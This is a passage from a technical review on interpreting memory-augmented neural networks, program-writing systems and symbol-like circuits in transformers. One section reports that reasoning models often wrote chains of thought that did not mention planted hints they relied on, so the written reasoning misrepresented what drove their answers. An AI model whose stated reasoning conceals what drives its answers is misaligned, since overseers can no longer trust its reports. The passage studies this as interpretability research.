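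Cai and colleagues' reset forcibly removes this kind of information. Papazov and colleagues' network reads one symbol from a small alphabet and never reads its position on the grid. In Delétang and colleagues' experiments, the internal states of the simple recurrent network that learned to tell even from odd formed just four clusters, as a procedure with finitely many situations should produce. The failure of transformers also fits this explanation, because their position codes are coordinates.

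But a network that reads a coordinate can still work on longer inputs. Delétang and colleagues' best LSTM sorted strings of up to 500 symbols almost perfectly, although its counts must have gone well beyond those in training. The theory allows this because it implies only that the training data doesn't determine the rule, and a network may still happen to continue a count correctly. The theory therefore cannot predict from the design alone which networks will fail.

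A test on short inputs can help predict whether a learned procedure will work on longer ones. He and Wu gave their machines the number of the current step as an extra input, then shifted that number and counted how many answers changed. When the machines reversed a string, wrote it twice or followed stack instructions, at most 0.05% of the answers changed, and accuracy was still perfect at length 500. The step number did no harm on these tasks, where the machines almost entirely ignored it. On modular arithmetic, between 33% and 55% of the answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%.

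Two results are harder to fit to the theory. Papazov and colleagues round every symbol and move to a single choice, but not the network's internal state, so small errors could have built up over 30 million steps, though apparently they didn't. The Neural GPU's trouble with long carries would fit the theory if the carry signal faded as it passed from cell to cell, but Price and colleagues did not trace the signal. Their comparison of design choices offers some indirect support. The Neural GPU cuts off its internal values at fixed limits to make them behave more like digital ones. Removing this cut-off reduced the share of runs that worked on longer inputs from 41% to 29% in small networks and from 53% to 45% in larger ones.

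Even with finite values, a machine can still fail if it has too few steps. The number of steps in ordinary long multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, which is probably why Delétang and colleagues' tape network scored only 58.5% on it. The multiplication procedure that He and Wu wrote by hand for their own machine was exact at every length they tested, up to 100, when it had about $n^2/2$ extra steps for an input of length $n$. Without the extra steps it scored no more than 52%, even though its rule was correct.

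## What memory traces and written programs reveal about the computation

High scores on long inputs suggest that a network has learned a general procedure, but don't show which one. For a Neural Turing Machine or a Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), researchers can examine the memory trace, which records what the network read and wrote, where and when, during one run. If a system writes programs, they can read the program. Traces and programs are much easier to follow than thousands of weights, but a neural network still chooses the memory operations or writes the program.

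### Algorithms inferred from traces

In 2014, Graves and colleagues plotted the trace of a Neural Turing Machine as it copied one test sequence. While the input arrived, the write head put nearly all its weight on a single location and moved one location along at each step. During the output, the read head went through the same locations in the same order, and the vectors it read matched the ones the write head had added. They summarised the procedure in pseudocode, which in Python would look roughly like this:

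```python
head = start
while not end_of_input():
    memory[head] = next_input()
    head = head + 1
head = start
while True:
    output(memory[head])
    head = head + 1
```

The machine uses its location shift to move along the sequence and a content lookup to jump back to the start. Graves and colleagues remark that a human programmer would do much the same in a low-level language.

However, the code describes a procedure that the network only approximates. The code would copy 120 vectors correctly, but the network produced one of them twice, and the code leaves out whatever caused this error.

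The trace for associative recall was harder to interpret. In this task the network is given an item from a list and has to produce the next one, and each item consists of three vectors. The read head went straight to the first vector of the correct item, although nothing in the query resembled that item. To explain this, Graves and colleagues looked at the earlier writes. The controller also wrote to memory when it received the marker between two items, and it wrote a different vector each time. They concluded that this vector was a compressed summary of the item that had just ended.

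With invented location numbers, the memory would look like this:

| Locations | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Item 1 |
| 4 | Summary of item 1 |
| 5–7 | Item 2 |
| 8 | Summary of item 2 |
| 9–11 | Item 3 |

If the query is item 2, the controller recomputes the same summary and uses it as a key. The key matches location 8, and a shift of one moves the head to location 9, where item 3 begins. This account is fairly convincing because Graves and colleagues checked that the key corresponded to the vector the controller had written at the marker. But the trace doesn't show how the controller, here an LSTM, compresses three vectors into one.

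For sorting, they tested a hypothesis with a simple calculation. They suspected that the machine used each vector's priority $p$ to decide where to write it, so they fitted a straight line to the observed write locations:

$$\text{location} \approx a + b\,p$$

The fitted locations closely matched the real ones, and the read head then went through memory in increasing order. This is closer to bucket sort, which puts each item directly where its value belongs, than to the heap sort the researchers had been interested in.

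A linear rule alone would not sort every list correctly. If the machine spread random priorities evenly over all 128 locations, about four in five lists of 20 vectors would have at least two vectors assigned to the same location. If the machine uses this rule, many of its sorting errors should involve vectors with nearly equal priorities, but Graves and colleagues did not report whether they did.

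A trace can also help explain a mistake. When predicting the next bit from the last five, the machine read the same location whenever the same five bits came up, and wrote to that location one step later. It added clearly opposed vectors after a 1 and after a 0, as it would if the location held a running count. At one point it made a clearly wrong prediction after the bits 01101, when it appears to have read the location for 01111, which differs by one bit.

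### Are feedforward controllers easier to read?

Graves and colleagues consider feedforward controllers easier to interpret than recurrent ones, and the structure of the controllers supports this view. A feedforward controller keeps no internal state, so anything the machine carries from one step to the next must be in its memory, the vectors it has just read or the positions of its heads, and a trace can record all of these. An LSTM controller can also keep information in its own cells, which a memory trace doesn't record.

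But a complete record may still be hard to read. A feedforward controller can imitate a recurrent one by reading and writing the same location at every step, and the numbers it stores there may be no clearer than the internal state of an LSTM. Graves and colleagues did not measure how well people could follow either kind of machine. A trace also doesn't show the thousands of weights that a feedforward controller's choices depend on.

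### Probes of the Underground map

A trace shows which row a machine used, but not what the numbers in the row represent. To find this out for the DNC, Graves and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover information from a system's internal state. They collected 40,000 vectors that a DNC had written while reading in graphs, and paired each with the connection the DNC had received at that step. A connection consists of two stations and a line, each with a three-digit code, so they trained nine classifiers, one for each digit. The classifiers used logistic regression, which scores each possible digit by a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. This method can do little computation itself, so when it succeeds, the information must already be in the vector in a fairly direct form.

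The journey examined with the probes began at Victoria. The instructions were to take the Victoria line north for two stops, then go one stop each on the Central line east, the Northern line south, the Piccadilly line west, the Bakerloo line north and the Central line east. The DNC had written each connection on the map to a separate memory location. One read head followed the links forward through the stored instructions, while another used content lookup to find the connections along the route.

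At the last step, the traveller is at Oxford Circus. The probes decoded the second head's key as a connection with a starting station and a line but no destination. They decoded the row that this key retrieved as the complete connection, from Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road, so the lookup had filled in the destination much as a database query would.

This is stronger evidence than a probe's success alone, because the decoded key, the decoded row and the machine's answer are consistent with one another. The published figure may make the memory look more orderly than it was, because Graves and colleagues sorted the locations by the order in which they were written and omitted decoded names irrelevant to the episode. The article doesn't report the accuracy of these nine classifiers.

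### The block puzzle and the first move

The strongest claim in the 2016 work is about planning. Graves and colleagues built a puzzle called Mini-SHRDLU, named after SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote around 1970 that moved blocks in response to typed instructions. The board is a 3 × 3 grid with up to six numbered blocks. On each turn, the player can move the top block of one column to another column, or pass.

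The network receives up to ten goals before it can move any blocks. Each goal has a letter and up to six constraints, such as "block 6 below block 2", which arrive one per time step. The network then receives one of the letters and must arrange the blocks to satisfy that goal. It learns by reinforcement, with a reward equal to the number of constraints it currently satisfies, minus penalties for invalid moves and for undoing a finished arrangement. DNCs learned the full curriculum, but LSTMs did not.

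The DNC's memory trace was easy to follow. The network wrote each goal's constraints to a series of locations, and when it received the letter T, its read heads focused on the locations that held goal T.

Graves and colleagues then tested whether these locations already contained the network's first move. In each of 800 episodes, they found the locations that the read heads used when the letter arrived. They took the contents of those locations from just after the DNC wrote the goal, up to about 60 steps before the first move, and averaged them into one vector. A logistic regression classifier predicted the first move from this vector with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for predictions based only on how often the network made each move. They concluded that the DNC had chosen its move when it wrote the goal, and so had "learned to make a plan".

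The 17% is a weak baseline for the classifier's 89%. The network receives the board as input while the goals arrive, so the memory may contain both the constraints and some information about the starting position, which together largely determine which first moves make sense. The classifier may have worked out the move from these, even if the network had not yet computed one. Logistic regression can't search through sequences of moves, so the classifier is unlikely to have done all of the computation, but it might have done part of it. A better baseline would have been the same classifier trained directly on the constraints and the board. The difference between its accuracy and 89% would have shown how much the network had added.

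### What changing the memory would add

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the machine uses that information, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

The inferred algorithms imply precise predictions of this kind. If a Neural Turing Machine copies with a loop, swapping the fifth and sixth memory rows after the input ends should swap the fifth and sixth output vectors. In associative recall, swapping the summaries of items 2 and 4 should make the machine answer a query about item 2 with item 5. If the answer stays the same, either the explanation is wrong or the controller kept the information somewhere else.

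A precise prediction is important because almost any damage to a working memory makes the output worse. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies this standard to the written reasoning of language models. Each edit in its tests has a known target answer, so the researchers can check whether the output changes to that answer.

The block puzzle would need a more careful edit. Replacing everything in goal T's locations would also replace the goal's constraints, so the DNC should make a different first move whether or not it had stored a plan. An experimenter would have to change only the part of the vector from which the classifier decodes the move, and leave the constraints intact. If the DNC then made the new move, that would be good evidence that it had stored a decision and acted on it.

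Neither the 2014 nor the 2016 paper reports an edit like these, and published examples for either machine are hard to find. The nearest test in the 2016 paper changed the number of memory locations after training. The result supports the claim that each connection has its own location, but the test doesn't examine what the contents do. Later studies of the DNC mostly removed a component and retrained the machine, which shows what the design needs to learn a task but reveals much less about how a particular trained network does it.

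The closest parallel to the missing experiment is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent's memory is the internal state of three LSTM-like layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it has no separate memory matrix.

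Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the agent's internal state to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They also trained the same kind of probe on the visible board, a comparison missing from the block puzzle experiment, and those probes did far worse.

They then used the probes to change the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to each square of the short route. At the start of the longer route, they added the probe's direction for moving along it. The edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they made edits of the same size with directions from untrained probes.

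| Layer edited | Agent takes the longer route (%) | Control (%) | Agent pushes the box the longer way (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control edits worked surprisingly often, so some of the effect probably comes from any disturbance to the short route. But the remaining difference is large, particularly in the third layer. The decoded plans also seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, much as the DNC seemed to search for a shortest path from both ends. The result makes the claim about the block puzzle more plausible because it shows that a network can learn by reinforcement to store a plan and follow it, though it doesn't show that the DNC did so.

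An intervention can also show that a network makes little use of an apparent memory. Some language models that process images produce a series of vectors between two special markers before they answer, and researchers commonly assume that these vectors store visual evidence. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, replaced the vectors with zeros, random numbers or fixed values, and average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 percentage points. When they moved the vectors from one question to another, the model gave the first question's answer 5.3% to 12.7% of the time, less than the 25% expected by chance. In several of the models, the two markers alone preserved 78% to 100% of the benefit. In one of the methods, the vectors varied with the image and the question, so a researcher who only inspected them could easily have mistaken them for a working memory.

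DNCs can also produce answers that hardly depend on their memory, as in the failed training runs that Franke and colleagues examined. The trace of such a network would still contain reads and writes, but they would explain very little about how it reached its answers.

### Explaining an answer by the rows behind it

La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, tried to generate explanations automatically from memory traces. La Rosa considers networks with an external memory harder to interpret by default than ordinary ones, because the stored vectors may have no clear meaning and a write can blend new data with old.

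The thesis therefore simplifies the DNC. The write head can only use free locations, so it rarely overwrites anything if the memory is large. The read heads use only content lookup, and the controller doesn't receive what they read. To encourage the network to use its memory, La Rosa also weakens the controller's direct connection to the output during training, much as Franke and colleagues did.

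A tracking program records which memory rows the network writes while it processes each word. When the network later gives an answer, the program lists the rows with the highest read weights, counts how many were written during each part of the input, and returns the part with the highest count as the explanation.

La Rosa tested this on the Story Cloze Test, where a system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. The simplified DNC got 72% right, the same as an LSTM alone. To check the explanations, La Rosa gave the network only one sentence of the story and measured how often it still chose the same ending.

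| Sentence kept | Same choice on test stories (%) |
|---|---|
| Ranked highest by the trace | 64 |
| Chosen at random | 56 |
| Ranked lowest by the trace | 54 |

There are two endings, so guessing would give 50%. The ranking therefore contains some information, but the highest-ranked sentence is only eight points better than a random one. In an untrained network, the highest and lowest sentences scored 56% and 55%, which suggests that the ranking depends on what the network has learned and not just on its design.

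The tracking program doesn't show how the controller works internally, and La Rosa points out two causes of error. First, the controller is connected directly to the output, so the network can sometimes produce an output without using what it reads from memory. Second, the controller is an LSTM, so the vector it writes at one word also contains information about earlier words. The program sometimes gives the highest score to the punctuation at the end of a sentence, probably because the controller's state at that point reflects everything before it.

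### Right answers from the wrong program

A written program avoids many of these difficulties. The interpreter does exactly what the program specifies, so the program and the data together fully account for the answer. The program does not explain why the network generated it.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, tested how much this matters with Neural Programmer, the system that Neelakantan and colleagues trained to answer questions about tables. Its programs consist of four operations, each applied to a column. For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it chose this one:

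```
reset, prev, first, print nation
```

Suppose the table looks like this:

| Nation | Gold |
|---|---|
| Norway | 16 |
| Germany | 12 |
| Canada | 4 |
| Total | 32 |

Here "reset" selects every row, "prev" drops the last one, "first" keeps the top row, and "print" returns its nation. The answer, Norway, is correct, but the program never compares medal counts. If someone sorted the rows alphabetically by nation, it would return Canada. A program with "max gold" in place of "first" would return the right answer in either order.

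Anyone who reads the program can see the fault, even though the answer is right. This is a real advantage over a memory trace, where the same shortcut would be much harder to recognise. Reading the program doesn't explain where the fault came from, however, so Mudrakarta and colleagues measured how much each word of a question contributed to the choice of each operation. They used a method called integrated gradients:

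$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the probability of the network's choice, $x$ is the real question and $x'$ is an empty one. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the calculation gradually turns the empty question into the real one and adds up how strongly the probability responds to each input along the way. The inputs' contributions add up to the total change in probability. For example, if the probability of an operation rises from 0.1 with the empty question to 0.9 with the real one, the contributions sum to 0.8.

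The word "gold" contributed most to "first". In the question "what ethnicity is at the top?", the network chose the operation "next" because of the word "at", and removing that word led to a wrong answer. Across the whole validation set, removing words such as "at" and "the" lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%.

The researchers then used these findings to mislead the network. They added phrases with no relevant content, built from words that had triggered operations in other questions. For example, "in not a lot of words" contains "not", which tends to trigger "next", "last" and "min".

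| Change to the questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.5 |
| "in not a lot of words" at the start | 20.6 |
| "in not a lot of words" at the end | 10.0 |
| Worst case over four such phrases | 3.3 |
| Worst case over two phrases without trigger words | 27.1 |

For the 3.3% figure, a question counts as correct only if the network answers it correctly with each of the four phrases in both positions, so no single phrase lowers accuracy that much. Phrases such as "please answer", which contain no trigger words, lowered accuracy much less. This is good evidence that the measured contributions reflect how the network chooses its operations.

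The table also influenced the program. When Mudrakarta and colleagues gave the network tables with an empty question, it still wrote programs, which they call table-specific default programs. For tables of medals, the usual default was "reset, prev, max, print", apparently because such tables often end with a row of totals. On average, 36.9% of the operations the network chose for real questions matched the default program. When the researchers altered the tables to measure the network's reliance on features such as row order, its accuracy fell by nearly a third, to 23%.

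Mudrakarta and colleagues did not test a Neural Symbolic Machine, but its programs leave the same question open. A person who reads `(Hop R1 PlaceOfDeath)` can see exactly how the machine got its answer, but not whether the network would choose the same program if the question used "pass away" instead of "die".

### Written reasoning that nothing executes

Language models often write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. No interpreter runs this text, though it may read like a program with comments. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the reasoning as faithful when the question affects the answer through the written text, and unfaithful when the question affects the answer directly, bypassing the text. In the unfaithful case, the text may look plausible without representing the computation that produced the answer.

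When a system gets its answer by executing a program, the answer depends on what the program says. If someone changes "first" to "last" in Neural Programmer's output, the answer changes accordingly. A language model can answer without relying on the reasoning it wrote, because it can still use the question when it produces the answer.

Experiments show that this happens often. Researchers add a hint to a question that points to a particular answer, then check whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). That figure applies only to questions with planted hints, which the model can answer without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which written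 reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem. Even then, someone has to test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, whereas an interpreter guarantees that the answer depends on the written program.

### A memory machine specified by hand

The controller and the program-writing network are hard to interpret because training sets their weights and nobody decides what each part should do. In *Modular Neural Computer*, Leon (2026) uses a machine with an external memory, read and write heads and a neural controller, but works out every weight from a known algorithm instead of training it. In Leon's experiments, a trained DNC learned to find the smallest number in a short list but did not do so reliably on much longer ones.

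Each memory cell holds one number, and some cells have fixed purposes, such as storing the current position in the list. At every step, the controller chooses which cells to read and write and switches on exactly one of several small networks, called modules. Every module receives the same numbers, but the inactive ones output zero. For the list 7, 3, 5, the computation is:

| Step | Position | Active module | Numbers compared | Smallest so far |
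|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Initialise | None | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | Update | 7 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Update | 3 and 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Stop | None | 3 |

The update module calculates the smaller of two numbers exactly. It adds them, subtracts the distance between them and halves the result:

$$\min(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a + b - |a - b|\right)$$

For 7 and 3 this gives (10 − 4)/2 = 3. After each position, the cell for the smallest number holds the minimum of the numbers up to that position. This is true after the first step and every update keeps it true, so the final result is correct for a list of any length that fits in memory. No such proof is available for a trained DNC, because nobody knows exactly what its controller will do in every state.

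The memory still uses soft access, but the machine multiplies each cell's score by 10,000 before applying the softmax. The matching cell has a score of 1 and all the others have 0, so the other cells get weights of about $e^{-10000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. Every read at a whole-number address therefore returns the stored value without blending.

Leon also built a version that sorts a list of $n$ numbers in $n(n+1)/2$ steps by comparing neighbours, and one that carries out A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a graph. The A* version records every partial path in memory, with its length so far and a pointer to the path it extends, so a person can follow the whole search. It works only on one graph with seven points, because Leon compiled its modules from a list of all the states that can occur on that graph. The modules would need new weights for a different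 graph.

The machine is readable because its designer already knew the algorithm and gave each part a known job. An external memory alone does not make a network readable in this way, since a DNC has one too. Leon suggests that an evolutionary search might one day find the modules and their connections automatically. Researchers would then have to work out what each module does, as they now do with trained controllers.

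## Symbol-like mechanisms in today's language models

A language model uses a design called the transformer, which takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It looks up information by content in nearly the same way as a Neural Turing Machine, though it has no memory matrix with write heads. Nobody assigns jobs to its parts the way Leon did in the hand-built memory machine, but researchers have found parts of trained models that behave like variables and pointers. Language models can also write code for ordinary software to run, as a Neural Symbolic Machine does.

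### Attention as a memory without an eraser

For every token, each attention head in a transformer stores two vectors, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. At position $t$, the head also produces a query $\mathbf{q}_t$, compares it with all the keys so far and reads a weighted average of the values. Here is the Neural Turing Machine's lookup, followed by the transformer's:

$$w_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_t K[\mathbf{k}_t, \mathbf{M}_t(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_t K[\mathbf{k}_t, \mathbf{M}_t(j)])}, \qquad \mathbf{r}_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\,\mathbf{M}_t(i)$$

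$$w_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_t(i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

In the second line, $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The names are confusing because the transformer's query corresponds to the Neural Turing Machine's key, while the transformer's keys label the stored data.

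A Neural Turing Machine compares its key with a whole memory row and then reads the same row, so the data in the row can spoil the match. Csordás and Schmidhuber added a mask to the DNC to fix this. A transformer avoids this problem by keeping the label and the data in separate vectors. It has no separate key strength, but doubling the length of the query vector doubles every score, which has the same effect as doubling the key strength.

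The two designs differ much more in how they write. A Neural Turing Machine changes rows in place, whereas a standard transformer adds an entry for each token and never alters the earlier ones. If x is 3 early in a text and 5 later, both entries stay in memory. A query that matched their keys equally well would return a mixture of the two, so the model also needs some information about their order. No write can damage earlier data, but the memory grows with the text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of its length.

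### Delta-rule layers bring back erasing

Linear attention avoids this growth by giving each head a single matrix of fixed size:

$$\mathbf{S}_t = \mathbf{S}_{t-1} + \mathbf{k}_t \mathbf{v}_t^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_t = \mathbf{S}_t^{\top} \mathbf{q}_t$$

The product $\mathbf{k}_t \mathbf{v}_t^{\top}$ is the same grid of multiplied numbers that Smolensky used to bind a filler to a role, and the matrix is the sum of all the bindings. Nothing ever leaves the sum, so old associations interfere with new ones. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, describe a series of layers that correct this with the delta rule:

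$$\mathbf{S}_t = \mathbf{S}_{t-1} + \eta_t\, \mathbf{k}_t \left(\mathbf{v}_t - \mathbf{S}_{t-1}^{\top} \mathbf{k}_t\right)^{\top}$$

Before writing, the layer reads the value the matrix currently returns for the key. It then adds only the difference between the new value and the current one, scaled by a step size $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the key for x is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the matrix has a single column. Storing 3 makes the column (1.8, 2.4), and reading it with the key gives 1.08 + 1.92 = 3. If x then changes to 5, linear attention adds (3, 4) to the column, and the next read returns 8. With a step size of 1, the delta rule instead reads the old 3, subtracts it from 5 and adds the difference times the key, which is (1.2, 1.6). The column becomes (3, 4), and the next read returns 5.

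If a key has all its weight on one row, the delta rule's write is the same as a Neural Turing Machine's write with a full erase. The example key is spread over both rows and the read is still exact, whereas a Neural Turing Machine with a blurred weighting leaves a mixture. The write doesn't change variables whose keys are at right angles to this one, but it does change those with overlapping keys. At most $d$ keys of $d$ numbers can all be at right angles to each other, so a small matrix can still hold only a few separate variables.

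Later layers also let old content fade. Gated DeltaNet fades the whole matrix at one rate, and Kimi Delta Attention gives each entry of the key its own rate. In both, a single number still controls how much to erase and how much to add. Gated DeltaNet-2 has a separate gate for each, much as the Neural Turing Machine had separate erase and add vectors in 2014. However, the 2014 erase vector determined which columns of a row to clear, while the new erase gate determines which parts of the key to use when looking up old content. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a Gated DeltaNet-2 model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. It had the best overall results of the recurrent designs they compared, with the clearest gains in finding facts hidden in long texts.

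*Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) adds a separately addressed erase step, so a layer can clear one association while it writes another. Such layers usually work alongside full attention in hybrid models, which can match the quality of a standard transformer with a much smaller memory.

### Induction heads find a match and copy what came next

A transformer's layers share a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which heads read from and add to. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, explain how two heads use it to continue a repeated phrase. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the mat. The cat":

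1. At the word "sat", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and adds the information "the token before me is *cat*" to a particular part of the vector for "sat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for a token that has *cat* in that part of its vector. It finds "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

The Neural Turing Machine that learned associative recall got the same result by looking up a match and then shifting one location forward. In the transformer, the shift happens before the lookup, when the first head labels each token with the one before it, so the lookup finds the answer directly. This is closer to the DNC, which records the order of items as it writes them, although the transformer uses labels instead of a table of links.

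One preceding token is often not enough to identify a matching context, since a word like "the" comes before many different nouns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes other heads that give tokens information about longer chains of preceding tokens. Induction heads can then find a place in the text that follows a similar chain.

### Heads that represent A and B

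An induction head needs an earlier occurrence of the same token or a similar one. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task where this doesn't help. A model receives two examples of a rule and an unfinished third:

```text
iac    ilege  iac
ptest  yi     ptest
ks     ixe    ?
```

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "ixe". The researchers drew the tokens at random, so the model couldn't rely on familiar combinations. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, answered 95% of these problems correctly. The evidence points to three kinds of head working in sequence:

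| Head | Layers | Where it attends | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | From the third item of an example to the item it repeats | The role of that item, A or B |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | From the end of the text to the third items of the examples | The role that should come next |
| Retrieval | Late | From the end of the text to the item with that role in the unfinished example | The token itself |

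The main causal test separates a token's role from its identity. In "cup, tree, cup", the last "cup" has role A, and in "tree, cup, cup" it has role B. Yang and colleagues copied a head's output at such a token from a run under one rule into a run under the other. The model should switch from "ks" to "ixe" if the output carried the role, but not if it carried only the token. Copying the outputs of some early heads shifted the model's scores toward "ixe", as did copying those of some middle heads at the end of the text. Another test, which kept the rule but swapped the two tokens in the unfinished example, identified the retrieval heads.

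The researchers also switched off attention heads, starting with those that had the largest effects in these tests, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off random heads, or the lowest-effect heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's roughly 5,000 heads to lower the probability as much.

Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from the induction heads described above, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.11. In a set of 13 models, the three-stage pattern also appeared in all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. The four GPT-2 models, the oldest, did poorly on the task and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. The same stages appeared for analogies between letter strings and between words, though the word analogies relied on partly different heads.

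*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel) found that the circuit is already present before a model performs well. Patching activations between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% with no examples and from 17% to 88% with one. The examples therefore seem to supply input to a circuit that the model has already learned in training.

### Varied data matters more than the transformer's design

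In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026), Li and Webb trained small networks on a similar task to find out where symbol abstraction heads come from. To measure how easily they could swap the roles, they subtracted the network's average activity for role A and added its average activity for role B at the third token of an ABA example. The flip rate is the share of problems where the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires.

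| What they varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always had the same role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The last row makes the reason fairly clear. When every token always has the same role in training, a network can learn which tokens are A's and which are B's without learning a general idea of either. It still scores near the maximum on ordinary tests. With a small vocabulary, such networks failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, so high accuracy alone is poor evidence of variable binding.

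Changes to the transformer made little difference. The flip rate stayed at 100% when each position had its own weights, and also when queries, keys and values all came from the same calculation. Replacing the dot product with a small network lowered the rate to about 90%. A plain network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach its best accuracy.

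Memory design may still matter, because the study tested whether a network can apply a rule to new values but did not test longer inputs. The problems with two rules had only five input tokens, and the plain network had a fixed number of input positions. The study's transformers also developed only the first of the three stages. Instead of symbolic induction and retrieval heads, they had an operation that rotated the stored tokens to move the correct one to where the output layer could read it. Li and Webb suspect that the full circuit needs more varied rules.

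### Following a chain, one layer at a time

Many tasks need several lookups in a row. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) examined a six-layer transformer that finds paths through trees with 16 points. The network receives a tree's connections in random order, followed by a goal and the starting point at the top, and has to write out the path. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

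The first layer labels the lower end of each connection with the point above it, much as the first step of an induction circuit labels a token with its predecessor. Each later layer can then look up the current point and replace it with the point above, so five of these layers can climb five levels from the goal.

To test this, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output for a different tree that had the same point at the relevant level. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed almost as well as before, as it should if the head passes on only that point. For longer paths, the network also worked out other pieces of the path in parallel and stored them at tokens it didn't otherwise need, such as commas. If that wasn't enough, it made an informed guess by favouring next points that weren't dead ends.

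A DNC uses a time step for each lookup and can take more steps for a longer path. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, which limits how many lookups it can make in sequence before the next token.

Variables in a program can form chains too. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs such as this one, but with 17 lines:

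```text
k = 2
j = k
b = j
w = j
#w:
```

The last line asks for the value of w, and the answer is 2. Chains were up to four steps long, and other chains served as distractions. The network first learned to answer with some number, which gave about 12% accuracy. It then learned to favour numbers from the first two lines, which was right 56% of the time. Finally it learned to follow the chain, which raised accuracy above 99.9%.

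When Wu and colleagues replaced the activity that represented the number at the start of the chain, the new number moved from one assignment to the next in successive layers. But when the answer was on the first line, the number often went straight to the end of the program by a separate route. The network had kept its first-line shortcut and added the general method to it, which a test of accuracy could not have revealed.

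### Is this variable binding or an approximation of it?

Millière and Buckner give the best argument that induction heads bind variables. The first head stores the preceding token in the same part of the residual stream, whatever that token is, and a head in a later layer reads it from there. The circuit separates storing a value from using it, and it follows the same steps for "cat" as for a meaningless string. An ordinary program likewise stores a value under a name and looks it up later. On this view, parts of the residual stream are memory slots, even though no engineer labelled them.

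Yang and colleagues' results support this argument in larger models. They trained a classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs for one set of tokens, and it was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set. Part of those outputs therefore represents the rule the same way whatever the tokens are. The retrieval heads also use the role to find a token stored elsewhere, as a pointer does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, accepts this as a learned form of variable binding.

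Some of the same data suggest that language models only approximate symbol processing. The outputs of the abstraction heads retain some information about the particular token, whereas a variable in a program works the same way for every value. Yang and colleagues leave open whether language models process symbols precisely or only approximately. Language models, like people, also reason better about some subjects than others, and incomplete abstraction could be one cause. The shortcut in Wu and colleagues' network and the guesses in the path-finding network are further reasons to doubt that the processing is precise, since a program could do either task without them.

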